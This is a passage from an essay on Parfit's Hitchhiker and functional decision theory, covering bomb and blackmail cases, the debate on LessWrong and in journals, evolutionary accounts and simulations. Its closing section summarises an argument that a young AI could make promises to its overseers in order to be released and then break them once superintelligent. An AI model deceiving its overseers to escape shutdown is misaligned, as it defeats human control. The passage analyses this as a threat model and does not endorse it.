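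A defender can answer that the chooser isn't entitled to treat the bomb as settled. One commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* said that the chooser's policy determines whether the scene is real or only imagined by the predictor. A predictor has to work out how she would respond to a bomb even if she will never see one. Another commenter couldn't make sense of this, arguing that whatever is happening to someone is real. When a reader raised the same point about blackmail, Schwarz gave a similar answer, saying he is sure that he is the real version of himself and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical.

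The suggestion is easier to understand if the predictor's simulation is conscious. The person looking at the bomb might then be the simulation, and by choosing "Left" she could save the real person $100. But a commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that this works only if she cares about her copies. A purely selfish chooser would reason that if she is the simulation, she will stop existing whatever she does, and if she is real, "Left" will kill her, so she would take the right-hand box. The commenter thought that this kind of selfishness might explain MacAskill's intuition and that UDT couldn't accommodate it.

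Others attributed the reaction to the bomb case to people's poor reasoning about tiny chances of terrible outcomes. One commenter thought that most of us wouldn't press a button that paid $100 and had the same tiny chance of burning us to death. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and lowering the predictor's accuracy to 99%. On average, people who would take the fine if they saw it then lose $10, while people who would pay $100 to avoid it lose $99. Under FDT, someone who can see the fine should therefore choose to lose $1,000 instead of $100. This is much less disturbing than choosing the bomb, but it is still strange, so the tiny probability can't be the whole explanation.

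*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a post from August 2025, argues that many critics overlook the assumption that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill doesn't seem to make this mistake. His predictor simulates the agent, and he uses the dependence himself to work out what FDT implies. He denies that the dependence should still guide someone who can see that the prediction was wrong.

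### Reasons to stop at the driver

The table compares the cases, counting ruin and death each as a loss of $1,000,000. The second column gives the loss that someone knowingly accepts by following FDT and could avoid by following CDT. The last column gives the error rate below which FDT leads her to accept this loss, assuming the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of people.

| Case | What she knowingly gives up | What she can already see | Whether she owes anyone | Error rate must be below |
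|---|---|---|---|---|
| The desert | $1,000 | She has been rescued | The driver | About 50% |
| Transparent boxes | $1,000 | Both boxes are full | Nobody, by any agreement | About 50% |
| Blackmail for $1,000 | $1,000,000, to save $1,000 | The letter has come | Nobody | About 0.1% |
| Blackmail for $1 | $1,000,000, to save $1 | The demand has come | Nobody | About 0.0001% |
| Having children | A happy life | She exists | Nobody, by any agreement | No predictor |
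| The bomb | Her life, to save $100 | The bomb | Nobody | About 0.01% |

The most obvious reason to treat the driver differently is that the traveller made him a promise. This would explain why many people pay the driver but take both boxes. But it doesn't support LDT, since a causal decision theorist who valued keeping promises would pay too.

The size of the loss could also matter to someone who isn't sure which theory is right. In the desert, paying is better by $979,010 under FDT and worse by $1,000 under CDT. If she weighs these amounts by her confidence in each theory, she should pay even if she gives FDT only a 0.11% chance of being correct. With the bomb, the left-hand box is better by about $100 under FDT, and the other is better by $999,900 under CDT, so she should pay the $100 unless she is more than 99.99% confident in FDT. By similar reasoning, she gives in to both blackmailers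 and leaves the $1,000 in the transparent box. This assumes that we can compare a dollar at stake under one theory with a dollar at stake under the other, which followers of either might deny.

A third possibility is that people should keep to a policy only when it has benefited them. The traveller in town has been rescued, and the chooser with two full boxes can collect her million, but the person facing the bomb knows that her policy has failed. A driver could put the traveller in the same position as the person facing the bomb by rescuing only people who would pour away the last of their water if he left them behind. A traveller who followed FDT would pour it away if he left her behind by mistake, provided such mistakes were rare enough. On Gauthier's later view, acting on a disposition is rational only while one can still believe that having it has made one's life go better, so she could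 drink the water.

Good predictors will blackmail someone who follows this restricted rule, because they can foresee that she will pay, and she will lose $100 in the bomb case. Many people would think that a small price for a rule that never requires her to burn to death. A defender of FDT will reply that she is now dropping a good policy as soon as she sees that it will make her worse off, which is what she accused the causal decision theorist of doing.

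The restricted rule doesn't help the woman deciding whether to have children, because she exists and her policy may well have benefited her. She could avoid FDT's conclusion by counting only the physical effects of her policy, as in updateless CDT. Her policy affected what the driver saw in her face, but it had no influence on her father. She may need both restrictions to pay the driver, stay childless and avoid the bomb. Even then, she has to leave $1,000 in the transparent box if the predictor based the prediction on studying her.

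## How the argument has been received and used

Most of the debate about the bomb and blackmailer cases has taken place on blogs and forums, where Parfit's Hitchhiker also became a standard example.

### From a blog post to a standard test

Yudkowsky introduced the modern version in his 2009 post as an example of a problem he had already solved. Someone on a summer project at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had asked him for a self-contained research problem, and the post lists several that timeless decision theory couldn't yet handle. He explained that the theory could handle Parfit's Hitchhiker because the driver's decision depends only on what he predicts the traveller will do.

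One of the unsolved problems replaces the digit of pi in the stranger's request with a fair coin. The coin has landed heads, and an honest predictor asks the chooser for $1,000. If it had landed tails, she would have earned $1,000,000 by being willing to pay on heads. Yudkowsky thought she should pay, as in the desert case, but he had no general theory that gave this answer. Dai's updateless decision theory, under which she pays, followed that August.

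Some readers complained that Yudkowsky was asking for help with a theory he hadn't published. One compared him to Einstein asking for help with black holes before publishing general relativity. Yudkowsky wrote the theory up the next year in *Timeless Decision Theory*, but the abstract mentions Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and a case called Solomon's problem, not Parfit's Hitchhiker. One LessWrong reader searched for the hitchhiker online, found no sources independent of the site, and asked whether Yudkowsky had made it up. Others replied that it came from Parfit's book.

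Academian's and Heighn's edits to the wiki entry show how the case became a test of decision theories. An early version called it a problem "in decision theory", which an editor changed to "a problem for testing decision theories". A later edit added FDT's answer. Yudkowsky's 2016 page also treats the case as a test and lists whether each theory's followers survive.

Yudkowsky thinks the case has an advantage over Newcomb's problem because the driver "acts for understandable reasons". Newcomb's predictor, usually called Omega on LessWrong, gives away a million dollars for no apparent reason. Someone who dismisses Omega as too strange to teach us anything can't so easily dismiss a driver who wants his fare and is fairly good at reading faces. But the more ordinary story also makes it harder for readers to set aside gratitude and honesty, as the case requires.

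The case also suited the 2017 paper on FDT because, by the paper's standard, both CDT and EDT fail it. Followers of FDT take one box in Newcomb's problem, as followers of EDT do, and smoke in the smoking lesion problem, as followers of CDT do. But in Parfit's hitchhiker, followers of CDT and EDT are both left in the desert, so choosing the better of the two older theories for each problem is not enough.

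### In the philosophy journals

By January 2019, Schwarz had published *On Functional Decision Theory*, his account of refereeing the FDT paper for a journal he doesn't name. He had recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the authors had already revised the paper once and serious problems remained, so the editors rejected it. Schwarz doesn't normally publish his reports, but he made an exception because the authors were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why philosophers had been slow to take up their theory.

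Schwarz thought the paper made a significant point, but he recommended against publication because it was unclear, poorly argued and badly placed in the existing literature. His disagreement with it was not the reason, since he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads. For example, the paper didn't mention Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* or Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory", although FDT closely resembles both. It also treated CDT and EDT as theories that everyone knew to be faulty, when defenders of each reject the supposed counterexamples. Schwarz denied that the editors had rejected the paper because its authors were outsiders, and noted that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

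In his post, Schwarz discusses blackmail, the prisoner's dilemma between twins, and Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, but not the desert case. Since he would take both transparent boxes, he would presumably also tell a purely selfish traveller to keep her money.

Another paper on FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus* by Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, had more success and appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. The manuscript acknowledges Gauthier and Meacham as predecessors but doesn't mention the desert case. Levinstein and Soares say that they chose problems with relatively uncontroversial answers, and that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to settle anything.

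In one of their problems, taken from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already perfectly predicted whether she will stay or go to Aleppo, and she dies if they end up in the same city. She values her life at $1,000. For $1 she can buy a coin whose toss Death can't predict, and use it to decide where to go. The coin would give her an even chance of surviving instead of certain death, which is worth $499 after she has paid for it.

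Under the versions of CDT that Levinstein and Soares discuss, she shouldn't buy the coin. Death's destination is already settled, so at least one of the two cities must give her an even chance or better of surviving, worth $500 or more. She therefore chooses a city without the coin and dies. Under FDT, she buys the coin because she recognises that Death would correctly predict any choice she made without it.

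Under EDT, she buys the coin too. She doesn't know where Death has gone, so unlike the traveller who pays in town, she doesn't have to set aside anything she has seen. The manuscript includes a case where someone has already seen the result of a prediction, the letter about termites, but FDT and CDT recommend the same action in that case. The paper's acceptance is therefore weak evidence of how philosophers would receive the argument for paying the driver.

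### Whether evolution favoured people who pay

*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, an essay that had appeared on LessWrong by September 2010, uses the desert case to explain where moral feelings come from. In its version, Omega rescues the traveller only if she will give him one cent after she recovers. Omega never errs, so everyone who recovers is someone who pays. The essay calls a situation like this a "Parfitian filter" and argues that natural selection is another. Genes that made parents unwilling to bear the cost of raising children died out, so the parents we see today are mostly willing. (Schwarz's example of the woman whose father followed FDT has a similar structure, but he uses it as an objection.)

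The essay considers two explanations of why a survivor pays Omega. She may care about Omega as well as herself, or she may care only about herself but decide by a rule that takes account of benefits her act doesn't cause. The essay favours the second explanation because it assumes less. Any survivor must decide in a way that gets her through the filter, so there is no need to suppose that she also cares about Omega. The essay explains parental care in the same way, while admitting that this is disturbing.

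On this view, a moral feeling is how it feels to recognise such a benefit without being able to say what it is. The essay applies this to experiments in which participants still call an act wrong after the researchers have removed every bad consequence the participants can point to. Joshua Greene, who discussed these experiments in his dissertation, thought the participants were relying on poor intuitions. (He is not the Greene who proposed inceptive maximization.) The essay suggests that the participants may sometimes be right, and that their mistake is to look for the benefit only among the act's effects.

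A commenter called Perplexed thought that evolution had changed what we want, not how we decide. In this view, people evolved to dislike breaking promises and to be bad at hiding their intentions. The hitchhiker promises to pay, the driver sees that she probably means it, and she pays because breaking her word would bother her more than losing the money. Perplexed therefore saw no need for a new decision theory. Another commenter agreed, and listed honour, reciprocity and care for one's family among the things people value. The essay's author replied that nobody would explain a payment to Omega by supposing that the survivor likes Omega.

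The two explanations predict the same behaviour when the price is one cent, but their predictions should differ in other cases. Someone who dislikes breaking promises will break one if the price is high enough, but she feels bound even by a promise to a driver who judged her by her boots. A follower of FDT would pay almost any price to a driver who reads faces well, but nothing to the one who looked at her boots. Most people seem to feel bound by a promise whether or not the other person could have predicted their behaviour. If so, Perplexed's explanation fits them better.

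In his post on FDT, Schwarz accepted that situations like blackmail and the twins' dilemma had probably come up often in our evolutionary history, but he too thought evolution could have dealt with them by changing what people care about. He recommended two books that develop this idea, Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions*.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a 2025 web page by MIRI staff, gives a comparable account of human honour. It argues that the benefits of a good reputation usually come only in the distant future. On this account, people evolved a general distaste for lying and cheating because natural selection could not easily have made them keep their word only when their reputation was at stake. This explanation relies on repeated dealings, which the desert case rules out.

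### A simulated population

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Noah Topper tried to settle the dispute with computer simulations. The main simulation uses Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, but Topper invites readers to imagine hitchhikers instead if they find that more realistic.

The population had 3,000 members, half following CDT and half FDT. In each generation, every member faced a 99% accurate predictor 100 times. The larger prize was 10,000 and the smaller 1,000. After each generation, 1% of the population reproduced and 1% died, with high scorers more likely to reproduce and low scorers more likely to die. Another 0.1% changed type at random.

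Followers of FDT could expect 9,910 per round (0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000), and followers of CDT 1,100 (0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 11,000). FDT spread so quickly that after 200 generations it made no difference if the population had started with only CDT followers.

Topper then ran the simulation six times with random prizes and a predictor whose accuracy was anywhere between 50% and 100%. FDT quickly took over in three of the runs, all with a predictor that was at least 68.9% accurate. We should expect FDT to have an advantage in about 61% of such draws. In the rest, the smaller prize is too large, or the predictor too unreliable, to make leaving that prize behind worthwhile, so followers of FDT take both boxes and do exactly as well as followers of CDT.

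Topper also simulated a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets 1. A third of the 10,000 players always defected, a third always cooperated, and a third followed FDT. Before choosing, each player received a signal of the opponent's type that was correct 90% of the time. FDT players cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT player. In the first generation, their expected payoff was 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they came to dominate the population.

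This result depended on how well the players could recognise one another. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, followers of FDT always defected, so they spread no faster than the defectors. They began to win when it was right about 65% of the time. They also had to meet enough players like themselves. When defectors outnumbered them about nine to one, the FDT followers took over only if Topper allowed random changes of type. The traveller, by contrast, benefits from being a payer even if nobody else is one.

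Topper says that if people who are willing to pay spread through a population, this directly shows the advantage that FDT's defenders claim. It does, but causal decision theorists already accept that payers do better on average. If Topper had counted only the rounds in which both boxes were full, CDT followers would have received 11,000 each time and FDT followers 10,000. So we can't use the simulation to decide which rounds to count when we judge whether a choice is rational.

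The simulation also does not favour FDT over Perplexed's explanation, because its followers of CDT all care only about the prizes. Suppose we added some who would feel so guilty about taking the extra 1,000 that they would leave it. The predictor would foresee this and fill the second box for them. If they reproduced according to the prizes they won, they would spread just as fast as followers of FDT. The simulation shows that a policy of leaving the money can spread, whatever the reasoning behind it.

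### Artificial agents

Yudkowsky's interest in the case came from AI. He expected self-modifying programs to abandon CDT, so he considered the theory of little use to anyone designing such a program. Topper makes the related point that a human driver has only the hitchhiker's face to judge by, whereas a program that could read another program's source code might predict its choices very accurately, or even perfectly.

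*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* never mentions the hitchhiker, but it describes a deal with a similar structure. A young AI that people could still shut down promises that, if they let it grow into a superintelligence, it will devote a significant share of the universe's resources to a future they would consider wonderful. Once it is superintelligent, nobody can make it keep the promise, and the text predicts that it will break its word.

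They accept that an AI could keep such a promise for practical reasons if people could tell which AIs would keep it and released only those. Their institute has shown how this can work between simple programs. A program called FairBot cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two versions of FairBot cooperate even if their source code differs. But people can't read an AI well enough to predict what it would do as a superintelligence, so the AI could reason that people would have released it whatever it was going to do later.

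In the desert, this corresponds to a driver who can't read faces and picks up payers and refusers equally often. A logical decision theorist wouldn't pay him either, because being a payer didn't improve her chance of rescue. The writers' prediction therefore doesn't require the AI to follow CDT. An AI that followed LDT would also break the promise, unless it valued keeping its word for its own sake.
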